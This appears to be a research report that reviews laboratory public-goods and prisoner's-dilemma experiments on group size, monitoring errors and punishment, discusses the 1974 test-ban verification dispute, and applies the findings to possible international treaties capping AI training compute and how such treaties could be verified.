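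Group size determines how soon that happens. In pairs, a first defection turns one other person into a defector, and in the next round the original defector still has a 91 percent chance of meeting someone who is still cooperating. In groups of six, the first defection turns five others at once, and after the next round practically everybody defects. The defector has less time to profit, so the threat can deter defection even when defecting earns more. Duffy and Xie set earnings to 1 for full cooperation and made defecting worth an extra amount, α, whatever the others did. With a 75 percent chance of another round, the contagious strategy deters defection for α up to 0.40 in pairs, 0.53 in groups of three and 0.65 in groups of six.

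To test this, they first placed a single student among eleven computer players who followed the contagious strategy, and told the student so.

| Players per group | α | People and computer players | Can the strategy support cooperation? | Students' cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 and 11 | no | 36% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 and 11 | yes | 80% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 and 11 | no | 44% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 and 11 | yes | 80% |
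| 2 | 0.3 | 1 and 11 | yes | 69% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 and 10 | yes | 42% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 and 6 | yes | 6% and 10% (two sessions) |

Students facing the same α cooperated much more in groups of six than in pairs (p = 0.006) or groups of three (p = 0.04). They evidently understood that the consequences of defecting would reach them sooner.

Cooperation fell from 80 percent with one person and eleven computer players to 10 percent or less with six people and six computer players, although the incentives were the same. Duffy and Xie did not test populations made up entirely of people, since they expected almost no cooperation. They also tested populations with more than one person only in groups of six, so they showed the advantage of larger groups only for people who know exactly what the others will do. The Düsseldorf study measured a disadvantage of larger groups, because only the need for trust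 varied with size there.

Neither experiment included errors, but under the contagious strategy errors would spread just as real defections do. If everyone in a group of six mistakenly saw one member defect, the other five would defect in the next round and nearly always spread defection to the whole population by the end of it. In pairs, the same mistake would take at least four rounds to reach everyone. The faster spread in larger groups makes the threat stronger, but it also leaves less time to discover the mistake.

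### When members can fine each other

In a larger group, each member has more people to watch and can spend less on fining each one, but each free-rider also has more people watching. Carpenter compared groups of five and ten, whose members changed every round, to test which effect is larger. He also varied how much members could see, since it is harder to watch everyone in a large group.

Large groups contributed no less than small ones, because punishment did not fall much with size. Contributions did fall when members could see only some of the others. According to a later discussion of the experiment, individuals in groups of ten showed signs of leaving the fining to others, but the larger number of potential punishers mostly made up for this. Casari (2005), cited in the same discussion, objected that a token spent on a fine destroyed more in Carpenter's larger groups than in his smaller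 ones. People tend to fine more when fines are cheaper relative to the damage, so the design may have hidden some of the negative effect of group size.

Letting each player watch only some of the others doesn't necessarily weaken a group. If each of ten players watches four others, each is watched by four on average, the same number as in a group of five where everyone sees everyone else. Limited sight also differs from monitoring noise because players know whose contributions they can't see. Free-riders can escape punishment, but contributors aren't mistaken for free-riders.

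Xu and colleagues (2013) compared groups of 4 and 40. Duffy and Xie report that individual fines worked in the large groups when the per-person return was the same as in the small ones, but not when the total return was the same. In the standard game with a per-person return of 0.4, a free-rider gains 12 tokens in a group of any size. If the total return stays at 1.6, the per-person return in a group of 40 is 0.04 and the gain from free-riding rises to 19.2 tokens, so the group needs larger fines to deter it.

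### Fourteen features at once

All these experiments changed one or two features and kept the rest fixed. The large online experiment by Alsobay and colleagues varied group size from 2 to 20 along with thirteen other features. In that experiment, fines raised contributions but lowered net earnings on average.

The researchers designed the study to predict where fines would help. Each design had one version in which groups could fine and one in which they could not. In the first wave, the researchers spread their designs evenly over the possible combinations and ran nearly all of them once. They trained statistical models on these games and tested the models' predictions on twenty new, randomly chosen designs, with 8 to 12 groups for each version. The best model explained about half of the variation in how well groups with fines did. None of 553 human forecasters, including 53 academics, predicted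 better, and the academics' average forecast was barely more accurate than guessing the same number every time.

The researchers then scrambled one feature at a time in the data to see how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling whether players could chat raised the error by 60 percent, more than three times as much as any other feature. Chat consistently made fines more worthwhile, perhaps because groups could agree on what they expected and whom to fine. The next largest increase, 18 percent, came from scrambling whether tokens started in the players' own accounts or in the shared pool. Scrambling the number of rounds raised the error by 11.5 percent. Longer games made fines more worthwhile only where players could chat, which qualifies the usual claim that punishment is worthwhile in the long run. The damage a fine did for each token spent hardly mattered, but it ranged only from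 1 to 4, so the study did not cover the 1:6 fines that worked best in Sydney.

Group size is not among the six features that Alsobay and colleagues list as most predictive. They discuss only features that predicted results well or pushed them consistently in one direction, so group size apparently did neither. It could still affect cooperation, because the models were given each design's performance without fines and could show only whether size changed the effect of fines. If larger groups cooperate less both with and without fines, group size would look unimportant by this test.

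Larger groups also usually had much more to gain from contributing, as in the experiments with a fixed return. The per-person return had to be high enough for the group to profit from contributions, and it never exceeded 0.7. It could therefore be between 0.25 and 0.7 in a group of four, and between 0.05 and 0.7 in a group of twenty. The middle of each range multiplies contributions by about 1.9 in the group of four and 7.5 in the group of twenty.

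One large group of fifteen strangers, who had accurate information, earned even more by using the chat to organize a ring in which everyone spent all their coins on rewarding one another. The researchers excluded the group as an outlier because its earnings were so high.

Players in some games could not see others' earnings or who had fined whom, but what they saw was always accurate, and everyone always saw each member's contribution. The experiment is the largest on group size and punishment, but monitoring noise was not among its fourteen features, so it provides no evidence about errors.

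### Errors and group size together

A limited search found no experiment that varies both the error rate and the number of players. Studies of noise usually use a single group size. Salahshour and colleagues, for example, used only groups of four.

Such an experiment might find that players in larger groups can each spend less on a fine and still deter defection. In the standard game with a per-person return of 0.4, assume that each token spent on a fine takes three from its target. Each player receives private reports of the others' choices, which are wrong one time in ten in either direction, and spends x tokens to fine each player who appears to have defected. In a group of n players, a defector loses an average of 0.9 × 3x × (n − 1) tokens and a cooperator loses 0.1 × 3x × (n − 1). The difference covers the 12 tokens gained by defecting if x × (n − 1) is at least 5, so each player must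 be ready to spend 1.67 tokens per apparent defector in a group of four but only 0.56 in a group of ten.

If players reduce their fines in this way, false alarms cost each cooperator 2 tokens a round in a group of any size, 1.5 through fines she receives and 0.5 through fines she wrongly imposes. If they go on spending 1.67 tokens each, false alarms in a group of ten cost each cooperator 6 tokens. A group of ten with a return of 0.4 could afford that, because full cooperation is worth 60 tokens to each member. If the multiplier stayed at 1.6, full cooperation would be worth only 12 tokens to each member, and false alarms would cancel half of that gain.

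Carpenter found that people punished only a little less in larger groups, even though more others could punish instead. When reports are accurate, this helps larger groups keep cooperating, but with errors each cooperator in them would receive more wrongful fines.

The noise experiments used groups of three to six. Some of them allow a comparison between groups with and without individual fines, and the table shows, in percentage points, how much fines raised or lowered the share of the possible gain from cooperation that groups achieved.

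| Experiment | Players | Wrong reports | Reports | Groups | Effect of fines, accurate reports | Effect of fines, wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambrus and Greiner, 2012 | 3 | 10%, false alarms only | public | fixed, 50 rounds | +9 | −29 |
| Grechenig and colleagues | 4 | 50% | private | fixed, 10 rounds | +10 | −34 |
| Mengel and colleagues | 4 | 40% | private | fixed, 50 rounds | not tested | −33 |
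| Van Miltenburg and colleagues | 6 | 20%, both directions | private | new every round | +10 | −6 |

With accurate reports, fines added about a tenth of the possible gain in groups of three, four and six. With errors, fines always reduced earnings, but least in the largest groups. This is weak evidence that size helps, because the groups of six differed in other ways. They were the only groups whose members changed every round, so nobody could take revenge. These students, in Utrecht, also rarely fined apparent cooperators and had already practised without fines. The losses didn't consistently rise with the error rate either, since 10 percent false alarms in Sydney reduced earnings nearly as much as 50 percent errors in Bonn.

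Two experiments by Ambrus and Greiner at the same university come closest to comparing group sizes. Both used public records, a 10 percent false-alarm rate and 1:3 fines, and multiplied contributions by 1.5. The earlier experiment had groups of three and the later one groups of five. In groups with individual fines, errors cut the share of the possible gain that players achieved from 37 to −9 percent with three players, and from 15 to 4 percent with five. The larger groups lost less, but they also achieved less without errors. They played 20 rounds instead of 50, and their members kept their identification numbers.

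To settle the matter, an experiment would need to test two group sizes, each with and without errors and with and without fines, for a total of eight conditions. With groups of four and eight people, and fifteen groups per condition, it would take 720 participants, more than twice as many as Ambrus and Greiner recruited in 2012. The researchers would also have to decide whether to hold the per-person return or the multiplier constant across group sizes, and the Nottingham results suggest that this choice alone could reverse the effect of size.

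## Studies of teams, officials and treaty games

Most players in these experiments were students who decided alone and for small sums. Governments decide after discussion among several people, who act on behalf of others and are often experienced negotiators. Researchers have tested these differences one at a time, but seldom in games with errors.

### Teams in place of individuals

Cason and Mui compared individuals with teams of three in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with execution noise. In most of their data, players chose a complete strategy from a list instead of deciding round by round. Teams could discuss the choice and decided by majority. They chose tit-for-tat and forgiving strategies more often than individuals did, but teams and individuals cooperated at similar rates overall. Always defecting was the most popular choice for both. Tit-for-tat performs poorly when there are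 errors, so using it more often gave teams no clear advantage.

In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2023) note that teams concerned about accidental defections tended to choose lenient strategies, while teams that appealed to game theory tended to always defect. These discussions may help explain the teams' choices. In a control condition without errors, both teams and individuals cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. The payoffs there made cooperation worthwhile for anyone who thought the other side was at least 5 percent likely to try it, which left little room for teams and individuals to differ.

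Cooper and Kagel's games had no errors, and their less generous payoffs raised that figure to 26 percent. At Ohio State University, 104 people played alone and 116 played in teams of two that talked by text message. Each game had a 90 percent chance of continuing after every round, and players met a new opponent after each game.

| | Individuals | Teams of two |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides cooperated in round 1, first game | 19.2% | 10.3% |
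| Both sides cooperated in round 1, last comparable game | 36.5% | 55.2% |
| Changes of outcome per game (between mutual cooperation, mutual defection and a mix) | 1.43 | 0.85 |
| Pairs no longer both cooperating in round 3, after both cooperated in round 1 | 16.0% | 1.4% |

Teams were more suspicious than individuals at first but became more cooperative by the end. Their messages show that many defected early because they feared the other side would. After long discussions, they tried cooperating for a few rounds to set an example. Cooperation rose faster among teams than among individuals, but the evidence for that difference is modest (p = 0.075), with only six sessions for teams and six for individuals.

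Teams were also steadier because teammates checked each other. When they disagreed about whether to change course, they made no change 87 percent of the time. Cooper and Kagel also tried pairs in which one person made every decision and the other only watched. These pairs behaved much like individuals, so the discussion mattered more than having a partner.

In a game with errors, a team that hesitates to change course may let a first bad report pass, but it might also take longer to recover if an error sets off retaliation. Teams that began in mutual defection changed outcomes 0.44 times per game, compared with 1.48 for individuals.

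Social psychologists have repeatedly found that groups cooperate less than individuals, which they attribute to groups' greater fear and greed. Their experiments typically consist of one long game against a single opponent. Cooper and Kagel's teams also cooperated less than individuals in their first game, and became more cooperative than individuals only after several more games. Governments rarely get to practise a treaty with several partners first, so the psychologists' design may be closer to real treaty-making.

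### Representatives who face errors

Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues (2017), in *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*, tested whether errors do more harm when people act for a group. In their experiment, 294 students in Amsterdam played 35 rounds with a partner. In each round, each player had ten coins and decided how many to give away. A coin was worth 50 cents to the player who held it and a euro to the other player. Half of the students played for themselves. The others learned that a lottery had picked them to represent a team from their university against a team from another, and that the whole team would share in the result.

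The partner was really a computer program that began by giving six coins and then copied the student's last move. In half of the games, an error removed three coins from one player's gift every fourth round. The giver knew about the error, but the recipient did not.

| Average coins given, rounds 2–35 | No errors | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 6.13 | 5.81 |
| Representatives | 6.15 | 4.96 |

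Errors cut giving by about 5 percent among individuals and 19 percent among representatives. The researchers attribute the gap to trust. Students with a kinder impression of the other player coped better with errors, and representatives formed less kind impressions. The difference in impressions was small, about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and nearly the same with and without errors. It did no visible harm when reports were accurate. Because the students rated their partners only after the game, a game that went badly may also have worsened their impressions.

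The result is in some tension with Cason and Mui's finding that teams and individuals cooperated at similar rates under noise. Cason and Mui's teams talked and played many games, while the Amsterdam representatives sat alone and played one, so discussion or practice may have helped the teams. The Amsterdam design also favored its hypothesis, because errors only made players look less cooperative and the program retaliated for every cut. Both studies had only two sides, so they cannot show what teams or representatives do when they suspect several others at once.

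### People with experience of negotiating

Students may also differ from officials in patience, skill or willingness to accept a loss over a grievance. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 Americans with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy and compared them with 132 college students. Sixty-seven of the 102 had held senior posts in government, some in Congress, the State Department or the Treasury. Most of the rest were senior company strategists.

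Both groups played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a $100 lottery prize, and the other states the smallest share she will accept. If the offer is lower than that, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept almost any offer. Rejecting one resembles imposing a fine, because it costs the responder something and costs the proposer more.

| | Students | Experienced decision-makers | p |
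|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $39 | $43 | 0.04 |
| Average minimum demand | $25 | $31 | 0.008 |

The experienced players demanded more, although they were also more patient and better at anticipating others' choices. Within the sample, people with those two traits demanded less, so neither trait explains why experienced players demanded more. Demands rose with years of experience. LeVeck and colleagues found no such rise with age among 1,007 people recruited online, which suggests that the rise comes from experience rather than age. Practice may teach negotiators to hold out, or those who give in easily may leave the profession.

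These results count against the idea that officials are too hard-headed to engage in the costly punishment seen among students, but they don't show that officials would fine the wrong people as often as students do. A responder's minimum demand always applies to the proposer's true offer, so she cannot punish a generous proposer because of a false report. It is also unclear whether people reject low offers and fine others for the same reason. LeVeck and colleagues cite work that finds no link between rejecting low offers and generosity in other games, and they list spite among the possible explanations for rejection.

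A broader 2022 meta-analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, covering experiments run on both political elites and the public, points in a similar direction. He concluded that scholars overstate how differently the two groups make decisions, and that many gaps in their attitudes reflect elites' characteristics, such as education, more than their expertise. The experiments were mostly about political choices, not repeated games with fines.

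Experimenters can recruit officials in useful numbers. Political Science Now's *How Do Politicians Bargain* describes an ultimatum game with 1,100 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. A public goods game with false reports would be harder to run because groups must play many rounds together, but experimenters could recruit enough officials for it.

### Players who stand for countries

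The best-known laboratory treaty games concern climate change and involve a different kind of uncertainty from monitoring noise. In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment in which groups of ten had to contribute enough in total to avoid a catastrophe that would cause every member a large loss. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and make a non-binding pledge. When players knew the exact threshold, most groups avoided the catastrophe. When they knew only the range in which it lay, groups contributed too little and the catastrophe became almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the damage made little difference.

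Suppose each of ten countries loses 30 tokens if the group's total falls below 100. If the total is exactly 100, a country that withholds one token saves 1 and loses 30. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 51 to 150. Withholding a token then raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, an expected loss of 0.3 tokens, so each country gains by giving less. Uncertainty about the threshold thus turns what would be a coordination problem back into a dilemma. In later work, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that cooperation broke down once the range became too wide.

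They also tested "pledge and review", the approach of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, in which countries set their own targets and review each other's performance. Review led players to propose and pledge more, but hardly changed what they contributed.

In all these games, players were unsure about nature, but nobody received a false report of what another player had given, so the games provide no evidence about wrongful accusations. The results show that a group can fail even when it can see who is free-riding, and they suggest that scrutiny without any material penalty adds little.

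### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

Real governments make accusations based on faulty measurements. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate approved it only in 1990, but both governments said they were keeping to the limit after it took effect in 1976. For much of that time, the American government reported that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit.

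van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give a detailed account. They were not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an advocacy group that set up seismic stations around a Soviet test site and sued the American government for test data. Other technical reviewers, however, reached the same conclusion about Soviet compliance.

American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. Officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two. For a test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half would exceed the limit. Combining two independent methods of equal accuracy reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5.

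Differences in geology also caused a systematic error. The analysts had derived their formula largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. Waves from the main Soviet sites lose less strength, so an explosion of the same size there looks larger. American scientists had known of the problem since the mid-1960s, when they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska and got an estimate of 300 kilotons.

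When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977, the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for geology, but it recommended only about half the correction the data supported. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests, so it accepted more false alarms to miss fewer defections.

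Suppose a site makes explosions look twice as large as they are, and analysts remove only half of the effect, leaving estimates too high by a factor of 1.4. With random errors of the size described above, a test of exactly 150 kilotons would read above the limit 84 percent of the time instead of half. Gathering more reports would make the mistake worse, because the average of ten such readings would be about 212 kilotons and would exceed 150 more than 99 times in 100. In the laboratory, errors are usually independent from round to round, so a patient player can wait for a run of bad reports before acting, but here such a run would have looked like proof of a violation even if every test had complied.

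American administrations treated the same measurement uncertainty in opposite ways. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered a factor of two good enough, because they expected to detect any sustained programme of larger tests and saw little military gain in a single one. From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly charged the Soviet Union with "likely" violations. In 1988, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for saying "it is likely the Soviets are violating the treaty".

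The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* sets out the sceptics' view that a factor-of-two error in estimating a test's yield made the treaty basically unverifiable, because a large test might pass as a legal one. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a government cannot choose which way the error falls. A 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in forty of measuring at or below the 150-kiloton limit, and an equal chance of measuring 600 kilotons or more.

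Several technical reviews found no basis for the charge that Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed overestimates of Soviet yields to a failure to allow for geology. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes statistical studies that found Soviet testing consistent with the limit. With the best available correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but no more than random error would produce if every test had complied.

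The Reagan administration wanted a different method, in which a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb records the speed of the shock wave. Officials expected it to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In 1988, each country measured tests at the other's site, and Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans use the cable method on an American explosion. According to press reports, the cable measurement was 155 to 163 kilotons, which appeared to put the United States in violation. Soviet seismic instruments put the same test at 140. The State Department said the test was within the limit, and it very likely was, since errors of that size were normal for the method. So the cable method very likely gave a false alarm near the threshold, even though it was far more accurate than the instruments behind the charges against the Soviet Union.

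The next year, a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Four of them could be compared with estimates from one type of seismic wave recorded in Norway, and all four estimates were within 30 percent of the published yields. Four tests is a small sample, and the American government refused to release other yields the Soviet Union had supplied. In 1990, the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote that past evidence "suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint measurements with leading to ratification that December.

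This one case shows that monitoring errors between states can all point in the same direction, and that a government can repeat a charge for years after its own experts have found the flaw behind it. It doesn't show how often that happens. It also doesn't show that treaties generally survive false alarms, because this one had unusual advantages. It had two main parties, and both had been free to test larger prototypes until 1976, so they had less to gain from cheating. They had also built in some leniency by agreeing to excuse one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. The United States responded to the supposed violations by protesting and withholding ratification, but it kept observing the limit.

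Laboratory games also leave out a motive for exaggerating uncertainty. Players who fine a cooperator after a false report gain nothing from the error, but a government that wants to leave an agreement, or avoid a stricter one, may benefit from a doubtful signal. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a complete ban on testing exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one.

### The case for high standards of proof

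Grechenig and colleagues are among the few researchers to draw conclusions for international law from experiments with noise. In their Bonn experiment, students fined more when reports were less reliable. They argue that states face the same kind of dilemma over pollution, natural resources and nuclear activities. States have trouble finding out what others do, partly because sovereignty shields it, and they usually carry out sanctions themselves, which harms both sides. The researchers reason that if people punish readily on poor evidence, and wrongful punishment discourages cooperators, the law should restrain those who punish. They recommend high standards of proof, even where that would rule out sanctions altogether.

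They see existing law as consistent with this advice. International law limits the use of force, many treaties require their members to supply information, and many include weak sanctions or none. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice placed the burden of proof on the state claiming self-defence. Their example of punishment under uncertainty is the Iraq war, which its advocates justified by citing weapons that Iraq supposedly had.

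Grechenig and colleagues conclude that a group should apply the best sanction if the evidence is good enough and no sanction if it is not, and that anything in between is likely to be wasteful. The Bonn students gave apparent free-riders smaller fines when in doubt, but their groups still lost money.

The later Sydney experiment supports a warning against half-measures, but not a preference for weak sanctions wherever reports contain errors. Under false alarms, groups did worst with moderate fines, and strong fines were not clearly better than none. The Bonn results don't settle the question either. When reports were 90 percent accurate, groups with fines earned no less than groups without them. The clear losses came when half of the reports were wrong, a much higher error rate than that of the seismic estimates in the test-ban dispute after analysts had corrected for geology.

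The experiment also did not test a standard of proof. It compared groups that could fine on any evidence with groups that could not fine at all, and a standard of proof lies between the two. Suppose that a group in the Bonn design could pool its three private reports on each player and fine her only if all three showed less than a full contribution. At 90 percent accuracy, the group would wrongly fine a full contributor one time in a thousand, and a complete free-rider would escape less than 2 percent of the time. Even at 50 percent accuracy, the group would fine 93 percent of free-riders and 12.5 percent of full contributors. Players could not apply this rule because they had no way to compare reports. It might also discourage rightful fines, as the agreement rules in Utrecht did.

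States have other options that the Bonn players lacked. They can bargain over the accuracy of reports, which the experimenters fixed. The two nuclear powers eventually exchanged data on past tests, allowed each other's instruments on site and accepted seismic stations on their territory. The players could not talk, so a contributor who was fined could not explain that a report had been wrong. States can protest, as the Soviet government did, though a guilty state can make much the same protest.

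Unlike the Bonn players, whose labels changed every round, states know who the others are and can weigh years of evidence before they act. This helps when errors are independent, but the test-ban dispute shows that a long record can also compound a single mistake. The Bonn players knew their games would end after ten rounds, and a fined player had little time to regain trust or retaliate. A wrongful sanction between states can bring years of retaliation, which strengthens the case for caution, but the longer future also gives each side more reason to repair the damage.

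That existing law resembles the experiment is also only weak evidence that the law is wise. States may write weak sanctions into treaties because they fear wrongful punishment, or because they want to be able to break the rules themselves. Grechenig and colleagues acknowledge that some of these features of the law arose for other reasons, and argue only that they may be beneficial anyway.

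## What the results can say about states limiting AI

Grechenig and colleagues took their legal examples from existing treaties and disputes. But as of early December 2026, no binding international limit on AI development is in force, so governments have no compliance to verify.

### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, and they have mainly agreed to talk. They held a dialogue on AI in September 2026 while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that month, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating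 about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

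A day later, the American side described more agreement than that. Trump said that he and Xi would work out joint safety measures for AI, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported (*Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither agreement.

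A wider group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France launched on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussions.

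The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, share information about serious incidents and give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers promise to maintain ways to shut down their models and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support independent testing. The Dutch text, unlike the Canadian text from the day before, lists verification as a shared priority. Neither version caps chips, data centres or training runs, or lets one state inspect another. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak.

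### The laboratory game and an AI treaty

Suppose several governments agreed to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and checked on one another by tracking chips and monitoring data centres. The table compares that situation with the experiments. "In direction only" means the results suggest which way an effect would go but not how large it would be.

| Feature | Experiments with errors | A possible cap on AI training | Do the results apply? |
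|---|---|---|---|
| Number of players | two, or groups of three to twelve | two or three leading states, perhaps with many others | yes for two states, otherwise in direction only |
| Who sees the reports | everyone sees the same report, or each player sees their own | shared inspection findings and secret national intelligence | in direction only |
| Errors | usually at an announced rate, independent of each other | at an unknown rate, possibly all in one direction, and violators can hide | in direction only |
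| Sanctions | small losses, over within a round | anything from a protest to an attack | in direction only for mild sanctions, not for attacks |
| Length of the game | known end, or announced odds of another round | no set end, but a race could end it | in direction only |
| One undetected breach | costs the others a few tokens | might settle the race | no |

Comparing these games to limits on AI assumes that every state gains if all of them hold back. Experimenters guarantee this by setting the payoffs and telling the players what they are, but nobody sets the payoffs for governments. A leader who thinks a cap would mainly slow his country's innovation would prefer an open race even if he were sure his rival would comply, so monitoring would not persuade him to accept a cap. In the Harvard experiment, players who always defected did best when the gains from cooperation were small, and lenient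 players did best when the gains were large. How much governments value mutual restraint may therefore matter more than anything inspectors can do.

### Two states or several

If only the United States and China matter, the experiments with pairs are the closest evidence. With two players, nobody has to work out who cheated, no majority has to approve a punishment, and nobody can leave the punishing to someone else. Two players also need less trust, as the calculations based on the Düsseldorf design showed.

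Most players in the Harvard pairs let a first defection pass. Their game had execution noise, meaning that a player could defect without intending to, and the same can happen under a treaty. A government can accidentally break a cap if a company on its territory trains too large a model, or if an official misjudges what the cap covers. The rival then sees a real breach with an innocent cause. Under monitoring noise, by contrast, the rival would receive a false report.

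The American and Chinese incident channel would let a government explain such a breach. In the experiment by Arechar and colleagues, messages like these raised cooperation only where both players already had a selfish reason to keep cooperating. Governments that doubt the agreement is worth having might use the channel mostly to make excuses.

The pair experiments don't all favour tolerance, though. Almost a quarter of the Harvard players always defected even at the most generous payoffs, and Evans and Sesmero's players became less forgiving when noise hid their partners' choices. Players in a laboratory hurt only their partner when they stop cooperating, whereas two states that resumed an AI race could endanger countries that had no part in their dispute.

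The results from pairs would be much less useful if there were a third serious competitor. If one state resumed training to punish another, the third would face a threat from both and would have to decide whether to follow. In the worked example of four players using tit-for-tat, one false alarm ended all cooperation within two rounds. Nobody seems to have measured how lenient people are in groups of more than two when they can't fine each other.

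A treaty limiting AI could have many members but only two or three competitors. Among the governments that signed the Paris Call, the Netherlands and Japan matter partly because their companies make machines for chip factories, and others matter because they host data centres. Such countries could report what they see even if they couldn't win an AI race themselves. The number of members with something to gain from a breach would then matter more than the size of the group.

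### What inspectors could miss, and what could fool them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, including inspections, documents from data-centre suppliers, satellite images, and cameras that would show whether anyone had diverted or tampered with chips. Inspectors would also check that a data centre had no hidden rooms, a practice modelled on how the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies the design of nuclear facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds power-grid analysis and human sources, from whistleblowers to spies, and rates human sources as highly feasible in less than a year.

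Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 130 megawatts. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some naval reactors produce that much, so a site could run off the grid, and that chips' computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts at around 500.

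The search would therefore produce many suspects. If inspectors screened 500 innocent data centres, with a 1 percent chance of wrongly suspecting each, they would raise five false alarms on average and almost certainly at least one. False alarms increase with the number of players in the experiments, but here they would increase with the number of sites, so even two states could generate as many as a large group does. Some detection methods also can't distinguish an underground data centre from other underground construction.

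Chips raise a similar problem. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its final location, which is called chain-of-custody verification. If a country held ten million AI chips and inspectors lost track of 1 percent, 100,000 would be missing. That is enough for the cluster described above, but careless bookkeeping, breakages and resale might also leave that many unaccounted for without any breach.

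Training runs are the hardest to detect, since the same chips can legally serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller clusters, which makes inspections for undeclared sites less useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblowers and chip records could still work. Rich players in De Geest and Kingsley's experiment exploited a similar gap by contributing only what a poor member might have given. Apart from such cases, defectors in the noise experiments could do nothing to make a false report more likely, whereas a state that broke a cap would try hard to cause one.

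None of these figures is an error rate like those experimenters announce to players. Governments could estimate the rate of false alarms by trying the methods on declared data centres, where they know the truth. To estimate the rate of missed violations, they would need to stage attempts to hide a cluster. Until they have such estimates, governments may disagree about how much weight a bad report deserves, as the Americans and Soviets did over seismic readings.

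The experiments still suggest which mistakes to expect. People with poor reports tend to punish more often and less accurately, and they do better when accurate information costs little. But nobody can use the Bonn or Sydney results to calculate how much a given satellite programme would improve compliance.

It also matters whether the accused can see the evidence. In Sydney, a fine discouraged contributors much less if they could see that the public record was wrong. Findings from a joint inspectorate would work like that record. A government that relies on a spy often can't reveal its evidence without exposing the spy. The accused state then sees only a hostile act, as players did when they received private reports in Bonn, and other members can't judge who is right.

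### Sanctions and the length of the game

Fines in the experiments took effect at once, hurt only their target and the punisher, and left the game unchanged. States would have some similar options, such as a protest or a temporary ban on chip sales. The results on mild fines, including the finding that wrongful fines discourage people who were cooperating, indicate the direction of the effects these options would have.

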